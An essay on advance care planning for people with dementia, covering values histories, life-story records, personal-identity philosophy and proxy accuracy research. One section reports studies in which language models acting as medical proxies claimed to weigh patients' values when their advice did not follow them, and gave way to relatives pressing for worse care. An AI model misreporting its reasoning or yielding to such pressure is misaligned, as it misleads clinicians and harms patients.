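A survey of people on dialysis in the United States suggests that a values history may not tell you much about whether someone would want a particular treatment. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* compares patients who would value care focused on comfort with those who would put living longer first or were unsure. An estimated 78 percent of the comfort group would want CPR, even though it is violent and often fails, compared with 94 percent of the others.

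A proxy who reasoned from "comfort first" to "no CPR" would therefore be wrong about nearly four in five of these patients. The value was still somewhat informative, since 22 percent of the comfort group did not say they wanted CPR, compared with 6 percent of the rest. That is a substantial difference between the groups, but relying on it to decide for one person is less useful than assuming that everyone wants CPR.

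The patients' answers may have been consistent. Someone might want a chance of being revived while life is still tolerable, and want comfort to come first once it no longer is. Others may have thought CPR works better than it does, or may never have connected the two questions. Only about a third of the comfort group had discussed stopping dialysis, and under a third had discussed hospice care. Doukas and McCullough's request for reasons was meant to bring out these differences. A patient who has to explain why they want CPR when they also prefer comfort will either give a reason the proxy can use or change one of the answers.

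### How language models respond to a stated value

An AI proxy reading Ruth's values history would also have to work out a choice from her values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this step on four language models. Each acted as a decision aid for a doctor and made recommendations for two patients, one having chemotherapy and the other with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions. One gave no preference, and the other twelve each added a statement in the patient's voice, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" followed by a wish for fewer side effects. The twelve statements were pairs of opposites on six subjects. Running every version once on each model made 104 trials.

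With every recommendation, the model rated how aggressive the treatment was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's four measures are:

- the default value orientation, which is the model's average rating when the patient has stated no preference (Basu recorded a similar rating for risk);
- the value sensitivity index, which is the size of the shift from that default divided by 4, the largest shift possible on the scale;
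- the directional concordance rate, which is the share of statements that moved the rating the way they should have, counting only the eight with an obvious direction;
- the value acknowledgment rate, which is the share of trials in which the model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values.

| Model | Default rating (1 to 5) | Mean sensitivity index | Moved the right way | Values acknowledged |
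|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

Basu concludes that the models always acknowledged the patient's values but changed their recommendations by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu equates this with 3 to 7 percent of the maximum shift, but it is 13 to 27 percent on the article's own index.

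Even those figures understate how responsive the models were. The average includes four statements, such as "I need a simple plan", that Basu didn't expect to affect aggressiveness. The scale also limits how far a model can shift. A model with a default of 2 can move three points up but only one point down, however strongly the patient feels. For each pair of opposite statements, the largest possible shifts add up to four points whatever the default, or 1.0 on the index. If a model shifted as far as possible on all four pairs and correctly ignored the other four statements, its average over all twelve would be 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33. Against that ceiling, DeepSeek-R1's 0.27 is a large response, perhaps too large, while Gemini's 0.13 is still low.

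The finding about acknowledgment is more worrying for anyone relying on an AI proxy. Gemini's rating failed to move in the right direction for three of the eight directional statements, yet the model reported acknowledging the patient's values every time. The prompt had told the models to take values into account, so a "true" in that field was weak evidence that they had done so. DeepSeek-R1, whose recommendations followed the values best, was the only model that ever reported that they had not influenced its recommendation.

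Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart patient. Having the model score each option against the patient's values, or disclose its own default leaning, raised the number of statements with the right effect from four to five out of eight. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its sensitivity. None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was a pilot in which each trial was run once and the models rated their own advice. Newer models have since replaced all four. Neither patient lacked capacity or faced a decision like Ruth's.

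### What a model assumes when the record is silent

The default ratings matter because a values history leaves open how much weight many of a person's values should get. In the heart case with no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own 2. If Ruth's record were unclear about hospital treatment, her care might depend on which company's model her proxy used.

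Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied these leanings on a larger scale. They put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 US doctors. Each dilemma was a choice between two medically reasonable options that served different values. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them leave. The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the dilemmas. The models usually discussed the values on both sides in their explanations before giving that answer.

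The researchers estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave to autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight models were within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the doctors as a group. These percentages are rough, because the top-ranked value changed for half of the models when other doctors relabelled which values each option served, though much the same models remained furthest from the doctors. A low weight on autonomy would be a serious fault in an AI proxy, since the purpose of reading the record is to respect the patient's wishes.

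Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences in each case that expressed values. Rewording them without changing their meaning changed fewer than 9 percent of three models' decisions on average, while reversing the values changed 23 percent. The models therefore responded more to meaning than to phrasing, but they still made the same recommendation in about three-quarters of cases after the reversal. Other facts may have justified this in some of those cases. An individual doctor may be just as unlikely to change a recommendation, but a patient can ask for a second opinion from someone with different leanings. A widely used AI proxy could fill the gaps in thousands of people's records in the same way.

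### When someone else in the conversation wants something different

Proxies also come under pressure. A son may want every treatment tried, or a care manager may find it easier to move Ruth than to arrange help at home. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested newer models in conversations with a simulated relative or pet owner who wanted medically worse care for a parent, child or animal. Across 450 cases of up to five exchanges each, they counted how often a model that began with appropriate advice ended up giving inappropriate advice.

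When the relative asked neutral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 4 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19 percent. When the relative kept asking for the worse option, they failed in 34 and 70 percent. Most of Claude's failures came early: it had failed in 7 percent of cases by its first answer and in 42 percent by its second. An AI system judged the advice and may have exaggerated the effect of pressure. On a matched sample, the AI judge found that pressure raised the failure rate by 47 percentage points, while two medical trainees found increases of 20 and 17 points.

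In a subset of the elder care cases, the researchers had the patient make the same request instead of an adult child. This apparently made little difference to how often the models gave way, with increases of 35 points for patients and 33 for their children. When the adult child pressed for worse care, the models seldom asked about the patient's preferences or advised checking them. They did so in 13 percent of the answers where they first went wrong, and in 18 percent of the final answers in conversations where they didn't go wrong.

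The relatives in Mishra and colleagues' study wanted medically inferior care, so the models could rely on clinical guidelines to resist them. Ruth's case would differ because both options in each of her two decisions are medically defensible, and only her record would favour one. A model that gives way on medical facts will not necessarily give way on a patient's written values, but it would be unwise to assume that it will resist pressure any better on those. In the child cases, an instruction to put the patient's care first cut the failure rate under pressure from 57 to 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40 to 32 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

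### Ruth's values history

Suppose that at 70 Ruth answers a few questions adapted from the two original forms.

| Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|
| Does length or quality of life matter more? | Quality, but I'm in no hurry to go. |
| What do you fear most? | Being kept going by machines for months with no way back. |
| How important is independence? | I don't mind help. I do mind being shut in. I'd rather risk a fall in my garden than be safe somewhere I can't go outside. |
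| What do you enjoy? | The garden, and having music on. |
| How should your money be spent? | On help at home. I have nobody to leave it to. |

These answers come close to settling the decision about her home. The conflict is between safety and the garden, and Ruth has ranked them. She has also agreed to pay for the help she would need to stay. If the danger is a fall and the residence has no garden, her proxy should keep her at home for as long as the money lasts. If the residence had a garden she could use, her ranking would no longer count against moving, whereas a rule such as "Keep me at home" still would.

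The answers don't settle whether she should go to hospital for ventilation. One proxy might reason that a few days on a machine are worth it for more summers in the garden, and that she feared spending months on one. Another might reason that she put quality first, that her dementia is already advanced, and that a frightening stay in intensive care could leave her more confused than before. Both interpret her answers correctly, but they disagree about how good her chances of recovery must be to justify ventilation, which she never specified.

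She could close most of that gap by adding one directive in Doukas and McCullough's style: "Ventilator: try it for up to five days if the doctors think I could get home again. Reason: I'm afraid of being stuck on it, not of the machine." Her proxy would then know to start treatment if going home was a real possibility, and when to stop. If she was improving on the fifth day and the doctors wanted two more days, her instruction would be to stop but her reason would support continuing, so she should also write down which of them her proxy ought to follow.

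## What do life stories and repeated conversations add to a form?

Suppose the safer residence has a fenced garden that residents can use whenever they like. Ruth's values history then doesn't favour either place. It would help her proxy to learn why the garden mattered so much and how she coped when she had to leave other things behind. People usually explain such things by telling a story.

In narrative advance care planning, the record is an account of how someone has lived, made decisions and got through bad times. The proxy reads it and looks for the choice that best continues that life. Toomey (2021) describes three philosophical theories about which of a person's own decisions the law should respect, and two of them help to separate this kind of record from a values history. "Essentialism" respects a decision that is consistent with the values and attributes that define the person.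 "Narrativism" respects one that follows from the person's life story. (The third theory, "Cognitivism", considers only how well the brain was working at the time.)

A person's life story can conflict with the values they list on a form. A man might list independence as his highest value but have moved in with his sister after each of his three operations. A proxy with only the form would keep him out of a care home for as long as possible, while one that also knew about his stays with his sister would be less sure that he would want this.

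*Proxy consent to clinical research participation* describes a closely related idea, the "endorsed life" approach of Phillips and Wendler. The proxy picks the option that best reflects or promotes the life the person valued, rather than trying to reproduce the decision the person would have made. Phillips and Wendler point out that even patients who never discussed treatment probably gave some indication of what sort of life they valued. The proxy also doesn't have to work out what Ruth would choose if she could briefly understand that she was 78 and had advanced dementia, a question that may have no answer.

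### Blustein's argument

The best-known philosophical argument for deciding this way began as a reply to an objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes. According to one influential theory, psychological ties such as memory and character make someone the same person over time. Severe dementia may break so many of these ties that the woman of 78 is no longer Ruth. If so, Ruth's wishes have no more authority over this woman than a stranger's, and her record loses its authority because of the same illness that brought it into use.

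Blustein (1999), in *Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story*, concedes that this is a serious threat if the question is what makes a person persist. The reply is that this is the wrong question. With the premises it borrows from the philosopher Marya Schechtman, it runs roughly as follows:

1. "What makes someone the same person over time?" is a different question from "What makes an action, an experience or a trait someone's own?"
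2. When people ask who somebody is, they mostly care about the second question.
3. On Schechtman's account, people create their identity by forming a story of their life, and an experience is theirs because of its place in that story.
4. A proxy who decides for someone is therefore adding to a story that is already under way, and should choose what continues it.

*Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story* calls this the "continuer view" and places it much closer to Ronald Dworkin, who gives priority to a person's earlier wishes, than to Dworkin's critic Rebecca Dresser.

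Step 4 looks like the weak point. Even if Ruth's life up to 70 is a story, it doesn't follow that other people must continue it in the same style, especially if a change would make her happier. The argument also doesn't remove the original threat, because if the woman of 78 really is someone else, she has no duty to finish Ruth's story.

Other philosophers have tried to close that gap. Jecker (2016), in *Advance Care Planning*, argues that earlier wishes can guide care even if the earlier person has ceased to exist, because the earlier and later person have a special relationship. The later woman lives in Ruth's house, sees Ruth's friends and doctor, and spends Ruth's money. Jecker compares the authority of earlier wishes with people's authority over what happens to their remains, but admits that the analogy is imperfect. It is weak because the later woman, unlike a corpse, can be miserable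 in a care home.

David DeGrazia suggests that the earlier person has more reason to care about the later one if she saw that later stage as a real part of her own story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that rationality requires people to care about their own future, so nobody can create that concern by writing a character into their autobiography. It also argues that a period of severe dementia can do only limited damage to a life story that has otherwise gone well, whereas the patient's interest in staying alive is vital. If that is right, concern for Ruth's life story gives her proxy a fairly weak reason to refuse the ventilator, but it could still help the proxy decide where Ruth lives.

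### Several endings can fit

A practical objection to relying on a life story is that a life can continue in more than one way. A retired teacher who has always been brave about illness might bravely accept intensive care or bravely decline it. In the niin & näin interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman compares a person's identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time. There are many acceptable ways to finish a tune, but most people can hear a wrong note. A life story may similarly rule out some options without selecting one of those that remain.

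How much a life story rules out depends on which parts of the life count. According to *Time's Passage and the Narrative Self*, decisions for people with dementia should consider the whole life, rather than rest on the moment someone signed a directive or treat the healthy, middle-aged self as the whole person. On this view, Ruth's contentment at 78 is as much a part of her story as anything earlier, and a proxy who ignored it would misread that story. Dworkin's supporters would presumably reply that by then she was no longer its author. So two people can agree that the proxy should continue the story and still disagree about what point it has reached.

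### People tidy their stories

A proxy also has to consider whether the story is true. Strawson's *Against Narrativity*, the best-known attack on narrative theories of the self, uses "revision" for changes that people make to their own past without realising that they are falsifying it. Strawson is sure that almost everyone who thinks of their life as a story does this to some extent, though it isn't inevitable. The changes aren't always flattering, since some people forget the good they have done and others fill gaps only to make the story coherent.

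Strawson gives a mildly reassuring example. John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified at the Watergate hearings about conversations that turned out to be on tape. Dean was often wrong about what people had said on a particular occasion but impressively accurate about their basic positions. A proxy could still use a record with errors like that. It matters little whether Ruth nursed her mother for two years or three if she is right that she resented it.

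*Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story* cites Schechtman's "reality constraint", which is meant to guard against invented life stories. A person's story of themselves has to fit the observable facts and roughly match the story that people around them would tell. Ruth has no relatives to confirm her account, but a neighbour or a former colleague could read it, or she could let an AI system check it against her old letters.

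Correcting her account may not always help, though. Suppose Ruth writes that she moved house without regret, but her letters show that she was wretched for months. It would be best to keep both versions. The letters are better evidence of how a move would affect her, but the tidied account is better evidence of how she thinks a person ought to behave, which a proxy should also know.

### People who don't see their life as a story

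Strawson's main objection is that the approach suits only some people. Strawson calls people "Diachronic" if they naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. "Episodic" people don't think of themselves this way. They may remember their childhood vividly, but have little sense that it happened to the self who is now remembering it. Strawson reports being Episodic, having "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative" and caring only about how things are now.

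Strawson accepts that any human life could be the subject of an excellent biography, and says the same of dogs and horses. A proxy could therefore find a pattern in Strawson's life and continue it, but Strawson would have no particular reason to want that.

Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, objects that philosophers have let Strawson's description of his own inner life reshape a debate. Strawson offers no surveys or experiments, only introspection and a list of writers, most of them dead. Taylor argues that people who lose the sense of their life as a continuous story, as after acute trauma or in borderline personality disorder, tend to function badly, so Strawson needs to show that healthy Episodics exist. Taylor also thinks an Episodic life would lack integrity. Lukić (2024) accepts that there may be a very small number of exceptions but denies that they amount to an alternative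 theory. Schechtman accepted Strawson's report and revised her theory to accommodate it.

Taylor is right that the evidence is thin, but Strawson isn't quite alone. In *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, Hyvärinen has "no trouble identifying" with the Episodic person. The inference from patients is also shaky, because an illness that destroys a person's sense of continuity may harm them in ways that someone who never had much of one wouldn't experience.

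A proxy needs to know only whether this person is Episodic, not how common Episodic people are. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* reports Daniel Brudney's view that the moral weight of substituted judgment varies from patient to patient. It depends on how unified the person was over time and at any one time, how far they had reflected on their values and endorsed them, and how committed they were to them. Someone like Strawson would score low on unity over time, so a proxy should rely less on his life story and more on his present comfort. An interviewer could ask Ruth whether she thinks of her life as a story. If she finds the question silly, she should probably fill in a form rather than record a life story.

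### How people make these records

The Institute of Medicine favours starting these conversations in early adulthood, with general values and the choice of a proxy, and making them more specific as the person ages or becomes ill. It considers written records important but not a substitute for talking. Doctors seldom start the conversation, though. In a 2012 California survey that the institute cites, more than three-quarters of adults said they would definitely or probably want to discuss their end-of-life wishes with a doctor if they were seriously ill, but over 90 percent said no doctor had ever asked. Among those aged 65 or over, the figure was 84 percent. People who are reluctant to talk sometimes change their minds after hearing from someone who had to decide for a relative without any guidance.

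Repeated conversations can show how a person changes over time, which one long interview can't. Gibson, whose New Mexico form has questions about hobbies and home life, describes a tension between capturing a person at one moment, as a photograph does, and following someone who keeps developing. With dated answers from ages 70, 72 and 74, a proxy could see whether Ruth was becoming more or less afraid of hospitals.

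In life-story work, a practice in dementia care, staff, relatives or volunteers help a person gather memories, photographs and favourite music into a book or recording. Carers use it to start conversations, choose music, or understand why someone gets restless at four o'clock, when school used to end. Because its main purpose is good daily care, the people compiling it may leave out a divorce or a year of depression, even though a proxy making a hard decision would learn more from those than from memories of holidays.

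A video of the person explaining their wishes lets a proxy hear which answers came at once and which took a long pause. But because video is vivid, a clip of Ruth at 70, fierce and funny, could easily outweigh a dull typed note from two years later in which she changed her mind. Each recording therefore needs a date and a clear statement of whether it replaces the previous one.

Some people write the directive itself as a narrative. In Bioethics Today's *My Advance Directive*, a clinician describes drafting a "narrative directive" after caring for a patient who had one. The narrative replaces the checklist with an account of what matters to the writer, what they consider a good quality of life, and which procedures they would accept. It therefore records both values and treatment instructions, as a values history can.

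### Preparing for the decision

Sudore and Fried think advance care planning has had the wrong goal. They want doctors to prepare patients and proxies to choose well when decisions are needed, with any directive as one piece of information among several. A family doctor can spread their three-step method over several short visits.

The first is to choose a proxy and make sure that person has agreed. Ideally the proxy comes to an appointment, so the doctor can check that they understand the role.

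The second is to work out what matters to the patient, and to keep doing so. The doctor starts from an illness the patient has had, or seen in a relative or on television, and asks what they would hope for in that situation, what would worry them most, and whether any condition would be worse than death. Sudore and Fried prefer these questions to questions about treatments because patients care most about how they would end up. After each later illness, the doctor asks whether the patient's views have changed and whether going through it again would be worth it.

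The third step is to agree on how much leeway the proxy has. The doctor asks a patient who wants every treatment, "What if your health changes and your doctors recommend against further treatment?" A patient who wants to stay at home has to consider what should happen if the care becomes too much for the family. The doctor also asks which decisions, if any, the proxy must never change. Relatives often report guilt when they could not keep a promise about dying at home, usually because they couldn't provide enough care to keep the person comfortable. Sudore and Fried think that permission given in advance may ease this guilt.

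If someone is unwilling to start and replies "I do not plan to get sick", the doctor explains how planning could spare the family stress and leaves the three steps for another day. Sudore and Fried drew the steps from existing research and, in 2010, left later studies to test whether following them would improve decisions. Sudore later developed PREPARE, a free website that uses videos to take people through similar steps without a doctor or trained facilitator.

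This proposal assumes there is somebody to prepare. Ruth has nobody, but the other two steps still apply to her. A proxy who meets her for the first time at 78 could read the conversations and see what she said when someone pressed her on the difficult cases. If the proxy is an AI system, it won't need protecting from guilt, which removes one reason for leeway. Ruth would still have the other reason, that the facts in eight years may be unlike anything she discussed.

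### Do relatives already know the story?

Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, tested whether relatives know each other well enough to make all this unnecessary. They recruited 90 pairs through a hospital in Riyadh: 30 married couples, 30 pairs of parent and child, and 30 pairs of siblings. Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life by priority, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would.

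People's guesses correlated more strongly with their own ranking (0.68) than with their relative's actual ranking (0.42). When the researchers removed the influence of the guesser's own views, the correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26. They attribute this drop, about 38 percent of the accuracy, to shared background. Yet three-quarters of participants considered themselves familiar or very familiar with their relative's health-care preferences, and average confidence in deciding for the relative was 3.35 out of 4.

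Participants also predicted whether their relative would accept each of four outcomes, including living in a nursing home until death. Each question had three possible answers, and participants were right 52 percent of the time. Siblings were right 67 percent of the time, spouses 55 percent, and parents and children 35 percent, though each group was small.

Sorting statements is a fairly limited version of telling a life story, and the participants were mostly healthy, with an average age of 35. Nobody in the study had heard or read an account that their relative had prepared for them, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. But they undermine the assumption that living alongside someone can replace such an account.

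### A page about the garden

Suppose that at 70 Ruth wrote this alongside her values history:

> I stopped playing at 58, when I got arthritis in my hands, and I was horrible to know for about a year. Then a pupil's mother gave me a tray of bean plants. I killed most of them, but the next year most survived, and I moved here so I could grow more. I cried when I left the flat, and by August I'd forgotten the colour of the front door. The garden is work, not the peaceful place people tell me it must be. There's always something that will die if I don't go out, and I like being needed.

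On the form, Ruth said that she enjoyed the garden and would risk a fall to keep it. From this page, her proxy learns that the garden took the place of the piano and that she likes having something to look after. So the proxy should ask the residence whether Ruth could have her own garden bed to plant, since a lawn that contractors mow would get her outdoors but give her nothing to do. The page also complicates the case for staying at home. If paid helpers now do all the digging and watering while Ruth watches from a chair, she may already have lost what she valued about being there.

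Two careful readers could still disagree. One might notice that Ruth has twice lost something she loved and built a new life around something else, and that the second time it took her only until August. To this reader, a residence with a vegetable bed and a piano in the lounge would fit that pattern. The other might notice that she chose the move herself, and that she recovered both times by learning something new, which advanced dementia prevents. To this reader, the familiar garden is the last place where she may still be able to do things from habit.

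Neither has misread the page. Most research on conversations like these concerns medical treatment, so it offers little help in choosing between the two. Someone could have gone back to Ruth while she was still 70, read the page aloud to her, and asked whether she thought she could do it a third time.

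## Do records help human proxies choose what the person would have chosen?

When a proxy reads Ruth's page about the garden, Ruth can no longer say which interpretation is right. Researchers therefore study pairs of patients and proxies in which the patient can still answer. The patient reads about an imaginary illness and decides which treatments they would want. The proxy separately reads the same description and predicts the patient's answers, and the researchers count how often the two match.

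Studies of proxies' choices use imaginary cases because a choice in a real case can't be checked against what the patient wants. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that there is no way to find out what treatment a patient wants once they are incapacitated. In one typical scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

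### What 68 percent means

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of people and their proxies, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. The proxies predicted the person's choice correctly 68 percent of the time. More than 90 percent of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a proxy would predict where someone wants to live. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 percent in studies that included scenarios with cognitive impairment. The middle half of the results fell between 64 and 75 percent, but the full range was 33 to 100 percent.

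Proxies may know less about the patient's wishes than 68 percent accuracy suggests, even though tossing a coin would get only half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. A study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gave 200 pairs of patients and proxies a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. They agreed in 192 cases (96 percent). But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always predicted "yes" would have been right more often than the proxies. The proxies identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

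Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here 97.5 percent of patients chose the drug and proxies predicted that choice for 97.5 percent, so they would agree by chance 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1 percent of the time. They actually agreed 96.0 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, even though raw agreement averaged 76.5 percent.

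When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, 17 proxies failed to predict that the patient would want the procedure, and nine predicted it for a patient who would have refused. If most patients want the same thing, proxies can score well overall and still make both mistakes about patients with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from leaving a record.

### Proxies' own wishes

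Many errors come from projection, in which proxies attribute their own wishes to the patient. In the Riyadh study, relatives' guesses followed their own priorities more closely than those of the person they were guessing about.

Projection can be reasonable, but only if the proxy's and patient's views are linked. A married couple's views may be, because they may have chosen each other partly for agreeing about such things and then come to agree more over decades together. Suppose 70 percent of people would want a treatment and couples' wishes were unrelated. A proxy who always gave their own answer would match the patient 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one who always predicted the majority view would be right 70 percent of the time. For projection to do as well, the correlation between couples' wishes would have to be about 0.29.

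A clear record should help, because it gives the proxy something to go on besides their own wishes. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) surveyed people about imaginary patients. When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents were more likely to choose the treatments they preferred for themselves.

### The 2001 trial

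The main test of whether a record improves proxies' predictions is a randomised trial by Ditto and colleagues (2001), *Advance directives as acts of communication*. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the proxy each patient had chosen. Of the proxies, 62 percent were spouses and 29 percent were children. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups of about 80.

| Group | Directive the proxy reviewed | Discussed with the patient? |
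|---|---|---|
| Control | None | No |
| 2 | Based on scenarios | No |
| 3 | Based on scenarios | Yes |
| 4 | Based on values | No |
| 5 | Based on values | Yes |

Every proxy then predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine scenarios. *Defective directives?* (American Medical News, 2009) describes one scenario in which the patient had been in a coma for six weeks after a stroke and had only a "very slight chance" of getting better.

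None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy, for any treatment or in any scenario. Fagerlin, who also worked on the trial, and Schneider put the accuracy of proxies without a directive at about 70 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement. With groups of this size the researchers could have missed a gain of a few points, but probably not one large enough to make proxies reliable.

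The one effect of discussion was that, among pairs in which the patient had never completed a directive before, people felt more comfortable and thought the proxy understood the patient better. Fagerlin and Schneider find it ironic that a tool meant to give people control instead "deceives them into confidence". That criticism seems too harsh if the comfort helps a widow live with her decision, but a patient who feels understood also has less reason to keep explaining their wishes.

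The result is evidence against both treatment grids and statements of values, but only for readers who already know the person well. Most of these proxies had known the patient for decades. Fagerlin and Schneider also mention two studies of doctors, in which directives did not improve the predictions of patients' own primary care doctors, but living wills did improve those of emergency room doctors who did not know the patients.

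A stranger has fewer preconceptions about the person than a spouse does, and more to learn from the document. Ruth's proxy may be in that position, and so would an AI proxy that knew her only through her record. The emergency doctors are therefore a better comparison for her case than the spouses. But a stranger's guess is easy to improve on, and a stranger with a document may still predict less accurately than a wife without one.

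### Conversations that improved understanding

Better results have come from planned conversations led by trained staff. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers in Wisconsin ran a trial at six outpatient clinics for people with congestive heart failure or chronic kidney disease. A health professional led each patient through a structured interview and helped them write down their goals for situations their illness might bring. According to Respecting Choices, the planning programme whose method the trial used, the trial had 313 patients and the comparison group received standard counselling about directives. Proxies in the interview group understood the patients' goals better than proxies in the comparison group did.

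A later trial, *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, had a similar result. Health workers at dialysis centres led the planning for 426 pairs of patients and proxies. These pairs agreed more about end-of-life goals than pairs who received usual care, and the patients were less torn about their decisions. Among proxies whose relative later died, those who had taken part were less anxious, though no less depressed or traumatised.

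Smaller studies have mixed results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which proxies predicted the patient's choices better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, proxies who had already discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, but these pairs may have known each other better anyway. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion made proxies less likely to answer "I don't know" but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

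One likely reason the Wisconsin interviews helped and the discussions in Ditto and colleagues' trial did not is that the two trials measured different things. A proxy can learn that a patient cares most about comfort and still be wrong about whether the patient wants CPR, as most people would be with the dialysis patients who valued comfort but wanted CPR. A proxy can therefore understand a patient's goals better without getting better at predicting which treatments the patient would choose.

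The patients also differed. People with heart or kidney failure have a fair idea of what may happen to them, and some have already experienced something similar. Ditto and colleagues' outpatients had to imagine nine serious medical situations, most of which they would never face. If the interview covers the same situations that the researchers later ask about, the proxy only has to remember the patient's answers. Those answers are still useful, provided the real decision resembles one of those situations.

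Skill in discussing directives probably matters too. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which researchers taped experienced doctors discussing directives with their patients. The median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor spoke for 3.9 of them. The doctors tended to cover the most hopeful and most hopeless cases and leave out the uncertain ones.

Ruth's illness is also fairly predictable. When she is 70, an interviewer could take her through the few decisions that people with Alzheimer's disease are most likely to face, such as treatment for pneumonia, difficulty eating, and a move into residential care. Since she has nobody to sit beside her and listen, she would need a recording of the whole conversation.

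### Readers who disagree with the record

All this assumes that a proxy who knows what the patient wanted will choose it. An experiment published in JAMA Network Open in October 2026 gives reason for doubt. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Nicholas and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people to consider two imaginary patients, one with dementia and one without. Both were 85, had depended on others for daily care, and were now unconscious in hospital with a sudden, severe illness. The researchers randomly varied whether there was an advance directive, who the proxy was, and which treatment was in question.

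Respondents supported life-sustaining treatment for 21.5 percent of the patients with dementia and 39.8 percent of those without, a difference of 18.3 percentage points. When the patient had a directive asking for such treatment, the difference was 18.6 points. The directive may have raised support for both groups, but it did not narrow the difference between them.

Some respondents may have assumed that the patient with dementia was less likely to survive, since the descriptions left out the chance of survival and the severity of the dementia. The researchers suggest that others wanted to spare the patient and family pain, or wrongly believed that nobody with dementia can have a good quality of life. But a patient who has asked for treatment has already expressed a view about whether life is worth prolonging. The best justification for overriding that view is that the patient may not have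 been thinking of dementia when they signed.

Ruth can remove that excuse by writing, "I know I may have dementia when you read this, and I still want the ventilator if I could get home again." The experiment doesn't show whether such a sentence would change anyone's mind, but a proxy who still refused the ventilator would at least have to admit that they were overriding her.

In the 2024 survey, Nicholas and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to ignore a patient's wish for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia, and more likely to choose unwanted treatment for a patient without dementia. Some respondents seem to have let their own view of which lives were worth prolonging outweigh the patient's.

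Overriding the record is a different fault from projection. A clearer record might correct a proxy who projects, because they are mistaken about what the patient wants, but more detail won't help if a proxy understands the record and overrides it anyway. The 2026 study recommends choosing a proxy who shares one's values and discussing goals with them regularly. Ruth can't do that, but she could ask for an independent person to review any decision that departs from her instructions.

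An AI proxy has no wishes about its own medical care to project onto the patient. It could still have learned the same low opinion of life with dementia from its training text. The models also gave different default recommendations for a heart patient, which shows that they don't start out neutral. The survey respondents were considering a stranger rather than a relative. A daughter might follow her father's instructions more faithfully than they did, or find them much harder to carry out.

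### Does advance care planning work?

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, three American specialists in palliative care (the care of people with serious illness) argued that advance care planning does not improve care at the end of life, although their own field had promoted it for decades (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021). Morrison told KFF Health News that "decades of research demonstrate advance care planning doesn't work."

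A 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews, covering 1,600 articles, found no evidence that advance care planning influenced medical decisions or made care more likely to match patients' goals. A 2020 review of 62 high-quality articles found no link between planning and quality of life or care that matched patients' goals. Five large randomised trials followed, the smallest with 282 heart failure patients and the largest with 12,479 nursing-home residents. None found a meaningful difference in these outcomes or in the use of health care.

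Morrison and colleagues think planning fails because eight things must all go right. Familiar ones include documents reaching the hospital and clinicians reading them. It is easier to overlook that the proxy must use substituted judgment and that the health system must provide what the patient asked for. Ruth's recorded wish to stay at home, for example, can't be met if there are no carers to hire.

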